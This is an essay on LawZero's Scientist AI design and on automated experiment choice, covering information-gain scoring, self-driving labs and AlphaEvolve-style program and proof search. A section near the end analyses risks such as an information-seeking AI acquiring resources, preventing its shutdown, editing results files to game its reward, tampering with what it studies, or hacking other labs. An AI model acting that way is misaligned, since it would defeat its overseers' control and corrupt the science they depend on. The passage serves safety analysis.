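Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. Each page an ordinary language model trained on would make it more likely to repeat the claim. If the pages were contextualized first, the model would mostly learn more about people who believe the Earth is flat.

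Facts are harder to separate from claims than these examples suggest. A table of cell counts in a journal is a measurement, but it is also the researchers' claim to have made that measurement, and researchers sometimes make errors or invent data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although epidemiologists had to infer it from many studies because no instrument measures it directly. Mistaking a claim for a fact is serious because no later evidence can lower the probability of a statement that the system has accepted as data. Bengio and colleagues would treat doubtful records as communication acts. They accept that a few errors will remain, and suggest data-quality checks and more frequent refusals to answer.

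### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor takes a statement, optionally with some context to assume, and estimates the probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's example, it might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model instead estimates how likely a piece of text is to come next, so it can give a familiar myth a high probability even though the myth is false.

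The Predictor can return a number after a single pass through the network, which is fast but may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. It can also use the Explainer, a second trained model that proposes intermediate statements relevant to the question. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true and how likely the answer would be in each case. The system repeats this for several sets of statements and averages the results.

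In the liver example, the Explainer might propose the statement "the liver breaks this drug down". The Predictor would give it a probability of 0.8 and estimate the chance of damage at 0.1 if the statement is true and 0.9 if it is false. The weighted average is again 0.26. This replaces the impossible sum over all theories with an average over a few relevant statements, and the doctors can see which one the answer depends on. For a mathematical conjecture, the intermediate statements might form the outline of a proof, and the Predictor could be much more confident after checking each step than at first sight.

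This is a change from the 2025 design, in which a world model generated theories and a separate machine drew conclusions from them. In the newer version, the world model is implicit in the Predictor's weights, and the Explainer makes explicit the pieces of it needed to answer a given question. Fornasiere and colleagues call the two parts the estimator and the generator.

They also argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them impartially. They base this on a result from the theory of computation, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted prover. Hypotheses can therefore come from a creative but unreliable source without corrupting the probabilities.

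The argument covers bad proposals but not missing ones. For example, if the Explainer had never proposed CDK11, the true target of the cancer drug OTS964, the Predictor would have spread its probability over explanations that were all wrong. It might have detected that none fitted the data well, but it could not have identified CDK11 unless somebody asked about it. The system's ability to make discoveries therefore depends at least as much on the Explainer as on the Predictor, even though most of the 2026 paper's formal results are about the Predictor.

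### If most text is claims

Outside mathematics and formal science, nearly every record would be a communication act. But users would ask questions in the factual form, because they want to know whether something is true, not whether somebody has said so. A model trained on thousands of records such as "this historian wrote that the harvest failed" might handle the bare statement "the harvest failed" poorly. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves.

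They reply with a rule that whenever a record reports someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the statements that might explain the record. To explain why the historian wrote that the harvest failed, the system has to consider whether it did. The Predictor then has to estimate a probability for the bare statement, and training adjusts that estimate according to how well it helps to explain the records. The Predictor would therefore be trained on statements in the factual form in every field, including those with no direct measurements. The data would also contain some real observations, such as results from medical studies.

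Bengio and his co-authors expect facts to be useful in these explanations because one fact can account for many claims. For example, suppose that a compound has a 30% chance of being toxic, and that each of three laboratories will report toxicity with probability 0.9 if it is toxic and 0.1 if it is not. All three report that it is toxic. A model that includes the compound's actual toxicity assigns those three reports a probability of 0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1³, or about 0.219. A model that uses only the overall 34% rate of toxicity reports, and treats the reports as unrelated, assigns them 0.34³, or about 0.039. Including the fact makes the data more than five times as likely, and each further report of toxicity increases the advantage.

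The first model also gives a probability above 99% that the compound is toxic, but this is right only if the laboratories worked independently. If two of them copied the first laboratory's report, the three reports provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability is 79%. Each record includes its source and date so that the Predictor can learn how reliable different sources are, and these details could also help it detect copying.

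Another worry is that the Predictor might come to treat "the compound is toxic" as if it meant "experts would call the compound toxic", which would explain most of the same records. Bengio and colleagues answer that the words of a claim appear in many settings, including translations, contradictions, measurements and logical consequences, and that a hidden second meaning would fit poorly across all of them. They add that people's beliefs mostly have causes in the world, so a good explanation of the beliefs will usually include the facts.

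This reply is convincing for fields with plenty of measurements but less so for others. Where experts share a mistake, their shared belief explains what they write better than the truth does. Before the gene-editing experiments, a model that read "tumours need MELK" as "cancer researchers think tumours need MELK" would have made hardly any errors, and only the new measurements would have revealed the misreading. In a field without such measurements, the two readings might always fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues say their assumptions about meaning are premises that developers will have to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X".

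### What the scaffold releases

Users would query the Predictor through the scaffold, which passes on the question and decides whether to release the answer. To decide, it has the Predictor estimate how likely certain harms would be if it released the answer, and how likely they would be if it released nothing. The system's designers choose in advance which harms to consider and how much extra risk to accept.

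LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to one of the listed harms. The scaffold therefore returns a symbol that means "no prediction". A toxicologist working on an antidote might receive the same symbol, unless the scaffold could reliably identify the user.

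Fornasiere and colleagues think two rules might be enough to make a public version safe. Users could ask questions only in the factual form and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. The second rule would stop someone from asking what an expert chemist would do to synthesise a drug. Taken literally, this rule would also exclude most of psychology and economics, so researchers in those fields would presumably need a less restricted version.

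The scaffold also has to handle forecasts that change what they predict. Suppose that the chance of a drug shortage is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability of q makes pharmacies hoard the drug, which adds q/2 to the chance. Publishing 20% would then be wrong, because it would raise the chance to 30%. The scaffold has to find a number that stays correct after it is published, so it solves q = 0.2 + q/2 and gets 40%. Some equations of this kind have several solutions, and the scaffold then chooses between them by explicit rules that an auditor can read. Forecasts don't affect how molecules behave, so this complication matters much more for public health and economics than for chemistry.

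### What remains to be built

The 2026 paper lists requirements that contextualization has to meet but does not give an algorithm for it. That is a large gap, because developers would have to contextualize enough text to train a system as knowledgeable as a modern language model. They also can't start from an existing language model, since it has already learned from uncontextualized text. But Bengio and colleagues do suggest fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data as an experiment, which could provide early evidence about whether the approach improves reasoning and safety.

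They argue that Scientist AI need not be less capable than a language model trained with the same data and computing power, because contextualization only adds information to the text. In principle, a user could recover an ordinary language model by querying the Predictor for the probability of each possible next word in a given text. They acknowledge that they have not tested this. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that the Predictor could represent as much as a language model, and training it might still be slower or more expensive.

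The claims about accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited computing power and data. Computing power affects how closely the Predictor matches the posterior. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor is overconfident about a question if it answers above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of such questions shrinks towards zero as training continues. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes the hard part, which is that training brings the Predictor's answers ever closer to the posterior on the questions people will ask. The proof doesn't establish how much training that would take.

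The guarantee also holds only on average over typical questions. The Predictor could still be badly overconfident about rare ones, and the questions that matter most in science are often unlike earlier ones. Bengio and his co-authors compare this to well-established theories that fail when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested.

A second limit is that even a perfect copy of the posterior can be wrong if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest when its answers are calibrated and do not depend on the effects those answers would have. A system can be honest in this sense and still be mistaken. If all of its evidence about MELK came from the earlier RNA-interference studies, it might honestly report that tumours probably need the enzyme. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the system would have no goal of understanding more than it can deduce from past data,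 so a person or some other program would have to decide that the evidence was too thin and arrange for more.

LawZero has published little evidence about how the design performs. LawZero's *Research* lists three papers: the 2025 proposal, the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, and an experiment on existing language models with between 8 and 32 billion weights. In the experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but the experiment didn't test Scientist AI. The list omits the 2026 paper, so other work may be missing too.

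The organisation now has the means to build something. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026, partly to pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure. LawZero has also advertised for a director to set up an evaluations team independent of its main research. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which is openly enthusiastic about the project, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system would first be used as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems, so evidence about its value for research may take longer.

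A blind test like CASP would be possible for hypotheses too. Communication records are dated, so developers could train a Predictor only on material from before 2017 and ask it whether tumours need MELK. They could repeat this for hundreds of claims that later experiments confirmed or refuted, and compare its probabilities with those of human experts at the time. None of the papers on LawZero's list reports such a test.

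## Choosing the next experiment

The statistician Dennis Lindley showed in 1956 that scientists can score possible experiments using only predictions of their results. A system that can explain and predict could therefore also recommend which experiment to run next, even though making that choice looks more like pursuing a goal than any other part of research does.

### Scoring an experiment before running it

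Lindley's score uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a result has two possible outcomes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, its entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an experiment x is the entropy of its predicted result, minus the average entropy that the result would have if scientists knew which theory was true:

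$$\text{EIG}(x) = H\big[P(y \mid x, D)\big] - \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, H\big[P(y \mid x, T)\big]$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the result. The second is the part due to chance, which would remain even if scientists knew the right theory. The difference is the part the experiment can reduce, which comes from not knowing which theory is right.

In the liver example, theories A and B had posterior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and predicted liver damage at the higher dose with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The overall probability of damage was therefore 0.26, so the entropy of the outcome was 0.83 bits, compared with 0.47 bits under either theory alone. The trial should yield the difference, about 0.36 bits of information, which is half of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about which theory is true.

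Now suppose that doctors could test the drug on cells in a dish instead, and that the theories predict damage with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The result is close to a coin toss, but it would be almost as uncertain if the doctors already knew the right theory, so the test yields only about 0.005 bits of information. An experiment is informative when the theories disagree about its result, not just when the result is hard to predict.

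The score is an average over the possible results, so a single result can leave scientists less certain than before. If the trial causes liver damage, which raises A's probability to 0.69, the uncertainty about which theory is true rises from 0.72 to 0.89 bits. If there is no damage, the uncertainty falls to 0.18 bits.

By the same calculation, treating more tumour cells with OTS167 in the MELK case would have scored zero, while disabling the gene would have scored 0.44 bits with the invented probabilities used earlier.

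### Training networks to propose experiments

Scientists can have too many possible experiments to score one by one. A chemist who can set ten ingredients to ten levels each has ten billion possible mixtures, and scoring even one of them means averaging over many theories and results. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training two neural networks. An estimator would predict an experiment's information gain from its description, and a generator would propose experiments that the estimator scores highly.

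The estimator would learn from simulated examples, each made in three steps:

1. The current generator proposes an experiment, with some added exploration so that it tries unfamiliar ones.
2. Scientist AI picks a theory relevant to that experiment, at random but in line with the posterior probabilities.
3. Scientist AI picks a result at random, assuming that this theory is true and that somebody has run the experiment.

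The estimator's training target is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the result under the chosen theory divided by its probability averaged over all theories. In the liver example, if the second step picks theory A and the third picks damage, the target is log₂(0.9 / 0.26), or 1.79 bits. Theory B with damage gives log₂(0.1 / 0.26), or −1.38 bits. Individual targets vary a lot, but over many repetitions they average 0.36 bits, which matches the formula. A network trained on enough examples learns these averages and can then estimate the gain from experiments it has not seen.

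This training doesn't use a real laboratory, so the estimator is never rewarded for what happens in one. But it also can't correct the theories it learns from, so if all of them are wrong about the liver, its estimates will be wrong too.

The generator would be a GFlowNet, or generative flow network, a model that builds an object piece by piece and learns to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to its score. If three experiments score 0.36, 0.30 and 0.005 bits, an ordinary optimiser would always return the first, while a GFlowNet would propose them about 54%, 45% and 1% of the time. This variety is useful because the scores are only estimates, and the second experiment might be the best.

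Developers can make a GFlowNet behave more like an optimiser. If they raised every score to the tenth power before training, the GFlowNet would propose the first experiment 86% of the time. Bengio and his co-authors ask only that the probability increase with the information gain, so developers could choose whether to do this. The training resembles reinforcement learning, with the estimated gain as the reward.

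A generator that searches for high scores will also find experiments that the estimator has overrated. Ordinary code can catch some of these errors, because no experiment can be expected to remove more uncertainty than there is. In the liver example, an estimate of 2 bits must be wrong. Missing a good experiment is harder to detect, since the generator may never produce the best experiment if it looks nothing like the ones already tried.

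The formula also leaves out harm. The liver trial scores more than seventy times as high as the test on cells, although the trial could injure patients. Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI as a guardrail to filter out dangerous or unethical proposals.

### What it is worth to choose in turn

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen uses adaptive sampling as evidence that agents will learn better than tools. Sampling is adaptive when earlier results influence which data to collect next. Branwen points out that researchers who analyse a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed trial would need. They can also concentrate measurements on the quantities that are hardest to estimate, which he says can bring gains of 50% or more over dividing the measurements evenly.

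The advantage can be far larger than that. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at one of 1,024 dose levels, and each test shows whether one dose is toxic. A scientist who chooses each test after seeing the previous result can start in the middle and rule out half of the remaining levels each time, which takes 10 tests. A scientist who must choose all the tests in advance may need 1,023, because two neighbouring thresholds give different results at only one dose. Ten evenly spaced tests would leave about 93 possible levels.

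Choosing tests adaptively can take longer. If each test takes a week and the laboratory can run any number at once, the 1,023 fixed tests take one week and the 10 adaptive tests take ten. One compromise is to run 31 evenly spaced tests in the first week, which narrows the threshold down to 32 levels, and another 31 the following week to find it.

This example strongly supports adaptive choice, but the program that does the choosing is very short:

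```
low, high = 1, 1024
while low < high:
    middle = (low + high) // 2
    if toxic(middle):
        high = middle
    else:
        low = middle + 1
```

The program responds as well as possible to every result, but it has no preference about whether the threshold is high or low, and it can only request tests. Branwen uses "action" broadly enough to include choosing a data point, so by his definition even this program is slightly agentic. His statistical examples show that adaptive choice is valuable, but they are mostly explicit procedures that people wrote down, so they are weak evidence that the chooser has to be a model with goals of its own. His argument is more persuasive when nobody can list the possible tests in advance, because a short program then has nothing to choose from.

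### Looking more than one step ahead

The threshold program evaluates only the next test, which is enough for its problem. Other problems require planning. Suppose that a gene comes in two versions, and that bacterial strains A and B are each equally likely to carry either one, independently of each other. A scientist wants to know only whether the strains differ. Sequencing the gene in only one strain leaves the probability that they differ at 50%, so its information gain is zero. Sequencing it in both strains answers the question and yields 1 bit. A program that looked only one step ahead would score each sequencing test at zero and choose any crude test worth 0.01 bits instead.

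One solution is to score tests by how much they reveal about each strain's gene, so that sequencing A is worth a full bit. But a score that rewards all information about the strains would also reward measurements irrelevant to the comparison. Another solution is to score whole sequences of tests. The computation grows quickly, since 100 possible tests make 10,000 ordered pairs and a million ordered triples, even without accounting for how each result should affect the next choice.

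Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, trained a neural network to plan ahead without doing this search during the experiment. The network takes all the results so far and returns the next measurement to make. To train it, they simulated complete sequences of experiments and adjusted the network to increase the information gained over the whole sequence. They compared it with measurements fixed in advance and with methods that calculate the best next step after every result:

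| Task | Fixed in advance | One step at a time | Learned policy | Computing time during the experiment, one step at a time / learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find two hidden signal sources with 30 measurements | 8.84 | 8.78 | 10.93 | 8,963 seconds / 0.05 seconds |
| Learn how a person values delayed rewards with 20 questions | 2.52 | 4.45 | 5.02 | 25 seconds / 0.09 seconds |
| Learn a disease's infection rate with 4 observations | 2.02 | 2.08 | 2.11 | 1,935 seconds / 0.005 seconds |

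The scores measure total information gained, and for the first two tasks they are lower bounds. Adaptive choice doubled the information in the second task but added only about 4% in the third. In the first task, the step-by-step method did no better than fixed measurements. Its calculations were approximate, and a poor estimate of what the earlier results mean can lead to poor choices.

These errors also make it hard to tell how much of the network's advantage came from planning ahead. Foster and his co-authors therefore tried a problem small enough to solve exactly, with one source on a line and two measurements. The best single measurement is in the middle of the likely region, but the network took its first measurement a little to the left and then searched to the right. It gained more information in total than the exact one-step method, so in this case the advantage must have come from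 planning ahead.

A learned policy of this kind is closer to an agent than the one-step formula is. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) points out that choosing a sequence of experiments is mathematically a reinforcement-learning problem with information gain as the reward, and that other researchers have trained policies this way. Still, the policy that looks for signal sources can only output positions to measure at. The method also requires an explicit mathematical model of the experiment, which limited what the policy could learn.

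### From robot scientists to self-driving laboratories

Laboratory machines have chosen their own experiments for more than twenty years. Adam, the yeast robot, weighed each experiment's cost against how well it would separate the remaining hypotheses. In trials published in 2004, this method cost much less than picking experiments at random or always running the cheapest one. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs against tropical diseases. It tested some of the compounds in a library, fitted a statistical model relating their structure to their effects, and used the model to pick the next compounds to test. Eve found that triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need.

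A self-driving laboratory combines a method for choosing experiments with robots that run them, so the cycle can continue without a person. Many of these laboratories use a Bayesian optimiser to improve a property, such as a material's brightness. This is a different goal from learning as much as possible. An optimiser tends to avoid regions where poor results look likely, even if measurements there would show why the material fails.

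Some recent advances have come from measuring faster rather than choosing experiments better. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that varies the chemical mixture continuously and measures it as it flows past, which gives the optimiser much more data. Other advances have come from changing the system that chooses the experiments. In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model proposed batches of mixtures for making proteins without living cells, and received the results before proposing more. Success in a project like this shows that a language model can direct useful experiments, but showing that it chooses them well would require comparing it with an optimiser using the same robots.

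### Formulas compared with language models

Such comparisons are easier with simulated experiments. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) consists of ten simulated environments, including a spreading disease, a falcon population and people facing moral dilemmas. A language model chooses up to ten experiments by describing them in words, and then predicts new results. Because the researchers wrote the simulations, they could calculate the information gain of each choice and compare it with the highest gain among 100 random experiments.

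The six models tested struggled with the task. GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments. Another model predicted well in some environments despite choosing less informative experiments, so a model that predicts well doesn't necessarily choose experiments well. Telling the models what they were studying often didn't help. In some cases, a model made too strong an assumption, such as that a signal faded symmetrically around the centre, and did not revise it after more experiments.

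These models are now old, but a comparison with newer ones also favours the formula. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) assembled 96,000 biological hypotheses that published experiments had directly tested, such as whether a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene. A model is given up to 16 related results and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were better than chance at ranking true hypotheses above false ones, but their probabilities were so badly calibrated that their overall scores were not significantly better than always answering 50%.

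Igoe and his co-authors then trained a much smaller open model, using penalties that are lowest when a model states its true probabilities. They combined it with a rule that selects the experiment with the highest information gain. The combination gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model did when prompted to choose experiments. The rule worked better with possible results simulated by a trained model than with results drawn from past data. This is encouraging for Bengio's procedure, which also uses simulated results.

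This is the most direct evidence so far that a predictor and a formula can choose experiments better than a more general model. But the small model had trained on the same kinds of hypotheses, while the frontier models had no special training. When Igoe and colleagues held one field out of training, the small model's probabilities remained well calibrated in that field, but it became much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. The frontier models also lacked the tools an autonomous agent would normally have, and might have done better if they could have written code to calculate the information gain.

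Choosing experiments well may be hard to learn as a general skill. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models to copy a Bayesian program that picks the most informative question, but the skill did not transfer to tasks left out of the training. A formula avoids this problem because it is the same in every field, but it needs good predictions in each one.

### When every theory is wrong

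Information gain measures how well an experiment separates the theories already under consideration. If all of them are wrong, choosing experiments by information gain can lead scientists to collect bad data. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of assuming a straight-line relationship between an input and a result. Under that assumption, the most informative way to learn the slope is always to measure at the two extremes. If the true relationship is a curve, a program that maximizes information gain will keep measuring at the extremes and may never take the measurement in the middle that would reveal the curve.

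*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a fixed pipeline, despite its name. It uses a language model to spot oddities in the data and propose new theories, as a human scientist might, and ordinary code for everything else. The code fits each theory to the data, calculates its probability and picks the experiment for which the theories' predictions differ most. If the best theory predicts the results too poorly, the code sends the data to the language model to get new theories.

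Murphy tested his system on simulated chemical reactions, where it could control seven inputs, including temperature and acidity, and had to find a formula for the reaction's speed. He gives three examples, with 15 experiments each. His system and an earlier one based on a language model both found accurate formulas in two of them. On the most complicated reaction, the earlier system's error was more than twenty times that of Murphy's system, though it did better on one of the others. Murphy reports that his system needed fewer experiments than the alternatives across all his benchmarks.

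The design reduces the problem of wrong theories but doesn't eliminate it. The code requests new theories only after it detects a bad prediction, and it may not detect one if it never measures the middle of the curve. An occasional random experiment would help, even though the formula would assign it little value.

### Whether learning is a goal

A system that always runs the most informative experiment seems to have the goal of becoming better informed. The estimator alone doesn't have this goal. It calculates how much an experiment would reveal given certain theories, a question with one correct answer. The goal appears when a person or a program uses that answer to choose an action. The resulting system has no reason to favour one theory over another, which removes a common motive for distorting results, but it does favour futures in which it learns more.

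This preference becomes more dangerous as the system plans further ahead. A program that scores only the next test gains nothing by acquiring more equipment. The formula that Wei and colleagues give for autonomous research covers an unlimited future, over which a system could learn more by obtaining extra laboratories and computing power and preventing people from switching it off. Planning two steps ahead is enough to compare the bacterial strains, and a program that can only request sequencing could do this safely. The risk comes from combining long-range planning with broad knowledge and many possible actions.

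Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system designing real experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain. If developers reward a system for how much its uncertainty falls after each experiment, it could edit the results file so that every entry fits one theory. It would then become nearly certain of that theory and receive a large reward, although nobody had learned anything.

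If the formula uses accurate predictions, this trick yields an information gain of zero, because a predictor that accounts for the editing predicts the same entries whichever theory is true. The trick works when the part of the system that chooses actions can predict the editing but the part that measures uncertainty treats the entries as real data.

A system could also tamper with the thing it is studying. If scientists ask which of two strains will take over a culture, the system could make the answer certain by killing one of them. Rainforth and colleagues note that the formula is usually used on the assumption that the choice of experiment does not affect the initial probabilities of the possible answers. This assumption is safe for laws of nature, but not for forecasts about things an experiment can change.

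Some unacceptable actions don't involve tampering. Breaking into another laboratory's computers to read its unpublished results could be extremely informative, and the formula would correctly give it a high score. Preventing such actions requires a separate limit on what the system may do.

Bengio and his co-authors would exclude hacking from the set of possible experiments, and have the system make predictions about a hypothetical world that its computations can't affect. The exclusion is easy to enforce when an experiment is just a dose and a time, because no combination of the two can edit a file. Enforcing it is much harder when a language model describes experiments in ordinary sentences or code, because a person or a guardrail has to detect tampering in each new proposal.

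## Searching for programs, designs and proofs against a score

Choosing experiments carefully matters less when each one is quick and inexpensive. If researchers want a faster program, or a mathematical object with certain properties, ordinary code can often score a candidate within minutes. They can then try thousands of candidates instead of calculating which one would be most informative, and a short, fixed script can run the whole search.

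### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems of this kind, FunSearch in 2023 and its successor AlphaEvolve in 2025. Both use evolutionary search, with a language model writing variations on the best programs so far. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user of AlphaEvolve usually supplies the evaluator, the code that scores each program.

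One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. People first write a description of the problem, a simple program that produces a poor arrangement, and the evaluator. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Ordinary code selects some earlier programs from a database, mostly ones with high scores.
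2. The code puts them into a prompt, and the language model proposes a change.
3. The code runs the changed program, which outputs the position and radius of each circle.
4. The evaluator rejects the arrangement if any circles overlap or stick out of the square. Otherwise it adds up the radii.
5. If the score is high enough, the new program goes into the database.

Keeping only the top program would be risky, because every small change to it might make it worse even though a very different program could do better. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the loop to encryption software for Google's AI chips, mentions two ways to keep the programs varied. The system can divide them into separate populations, called islands, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

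AlphaEvolve is a fixed pipeline in the sense used so far, although its developers call it a coding agent. The model does not choose which program to work on, when to test it or when to stop. The pipeline's goal is written in the evaluator and in the rule for keeping programs, where anyone can read it.

In its best-known result, FunSearch found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with one fewer multiplication than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It also arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size. These are real discoveries, though most improve slightly on an earlier record.

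### How much the search method matters

Other systems soon matched many of these results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Another system, ShinkaEvolve, packed the 26 circles very slightly better than AlphaEvolve had.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether the evolutionary machinery was needed at all. They tried two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Repeated sampling asks a model for a program many times and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and asks for another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs when it makes new ones. Both had the same $20 budget per problem as ShinkaEvolve and used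 models from the same family. Four of the nine results were:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
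| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and at least as well as AlphaEvolve on four. AlphaEvolve did clearly better on the spheres, but it probably had a much larger budget and more expert hints, so its lead there may not come from its search method. Gideoni and his co-authors could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, which makes small differences unreliable.

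Changing the problem itself had a bigger effect. On the uncertainty inequality, a problem from mathematical analysis, every method lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Restating the problem improved the bound roughly twenty times as much as the search had. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which reached its best circle packing in all three runs with the advice but in only one with a minimal prompt.

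This is good evidence that a very simple loop can do the searching, but much weaker evidence about research as a whole, because people restated the problem and wrote the hints. Deciding that a problem needs a different formulation is an open-ended choice, and nobody has reduced such choices to a rule. A comparison that fixes the formulation in advance leaves out the step where an agent might contribute most.

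### The same model with more or less freedom

Machine-learning competitions allow a more direct comparison between fixed searches and agents. In 2024, OpenAI released MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past competitions on the website Kaggle. In each competition, the AI system must train a model that predicts well on hidden test data, and it wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

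OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds. In AIDE, fixed code keeps a tree of complete programs and prompts the model either to fix or improve one of them or to write a new one. OpenHands and MLAB are general agents, in which the model chooses its own next command. AIDE won medals most often, partly because it didn't let the model decide when to stop. Its code kept prompting the model for improvements, while the general agents often stopped long before their 24 hours were up.

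*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, a 2025 study from Meta, separated the search policy, which decides which program to work on next, from the operators, which are the editing steps the model performs. According to the summary in *ScienceFlow* (2026), more advanced search policies brought only marginal gains while the system kept AIDE's operators, and the operators were a key bottleneck.

*FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, running their experiments on the same infrastructure. A greedy method, which always builds on the best result so far, nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to work better when there were many ways to improve a program, and broader searches when there were few. A seventh agent, which started exploring more widely once progress stalled, beat the other six. A programmer could add that rule to a scaffold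 in a few lines of code.

AIDE has fallen behind other systems. In *MARS* (2026), AIDE with Gemini 2.5 Pro won medals in 15.6% of attempts on a set of MLE-bench competitions. The official leaderboard lists Famou-Agent at 33.3% with the same model. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview, AIDE reached 17.8% and Leeroo reached 40%. Changing the scaffold seems to have mattered far more than changing the model, although the leaderboard runs may have had different equipment or time limits. The figures also don't show that the better systems gave the model more freedom.

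### Searching for proofs

The evidence for free agents is stronger in mathematics, where a computer can check a whole argument. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small trusted program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

Unlike most scores, a proof checker only answers yes or no, so an evolutionary search can't use it to tell which failed attempts are closer to a proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus gets around this. The system evolves proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps where steps are missing. Language models rank the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and code converts the rankings into ratings like those of chess players. Lean still checks the finished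 proof, so a bad ranking can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted. Fornasiere and colleagues want the same separation between an untrusted source of ideas and a trustworthy judge.

AlphaProof Nexus proved or disproved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and 9 of 353 formal statements based on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried a basic system that alternates between writing a proof and checking it. It solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

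*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to language models in a minimal agent. Each model could run commands, edit files and check its remaining budget, and it chose its own steps until it had a proof or had spent $50. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar cost of about $10 per solution. Adamczewski suggests that giving a model simple tools and letting it decide how to use them may be better than prescribing how it should work.

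The comparison does not isolate the effect of freedom, because the models differed. AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the other system used Claude Opus 4.8, which came out about three months later. A fair test would run both designs with the same model. Still, the result shows that fixed search's 2024 lead over general agents was not permanent. One possible reason is that newer models are better at persisting with a long task, so they no longer need code to keep them working.

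More elaborate agents did no better than the minimal one on a random sample of 100 conjectures. Adamczewski gave some models a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and others a scaffold with persistent memory and the ability to delegate work to further agents. The success rate did rise with spending, by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

### Agents that follow fixed rules for finishing

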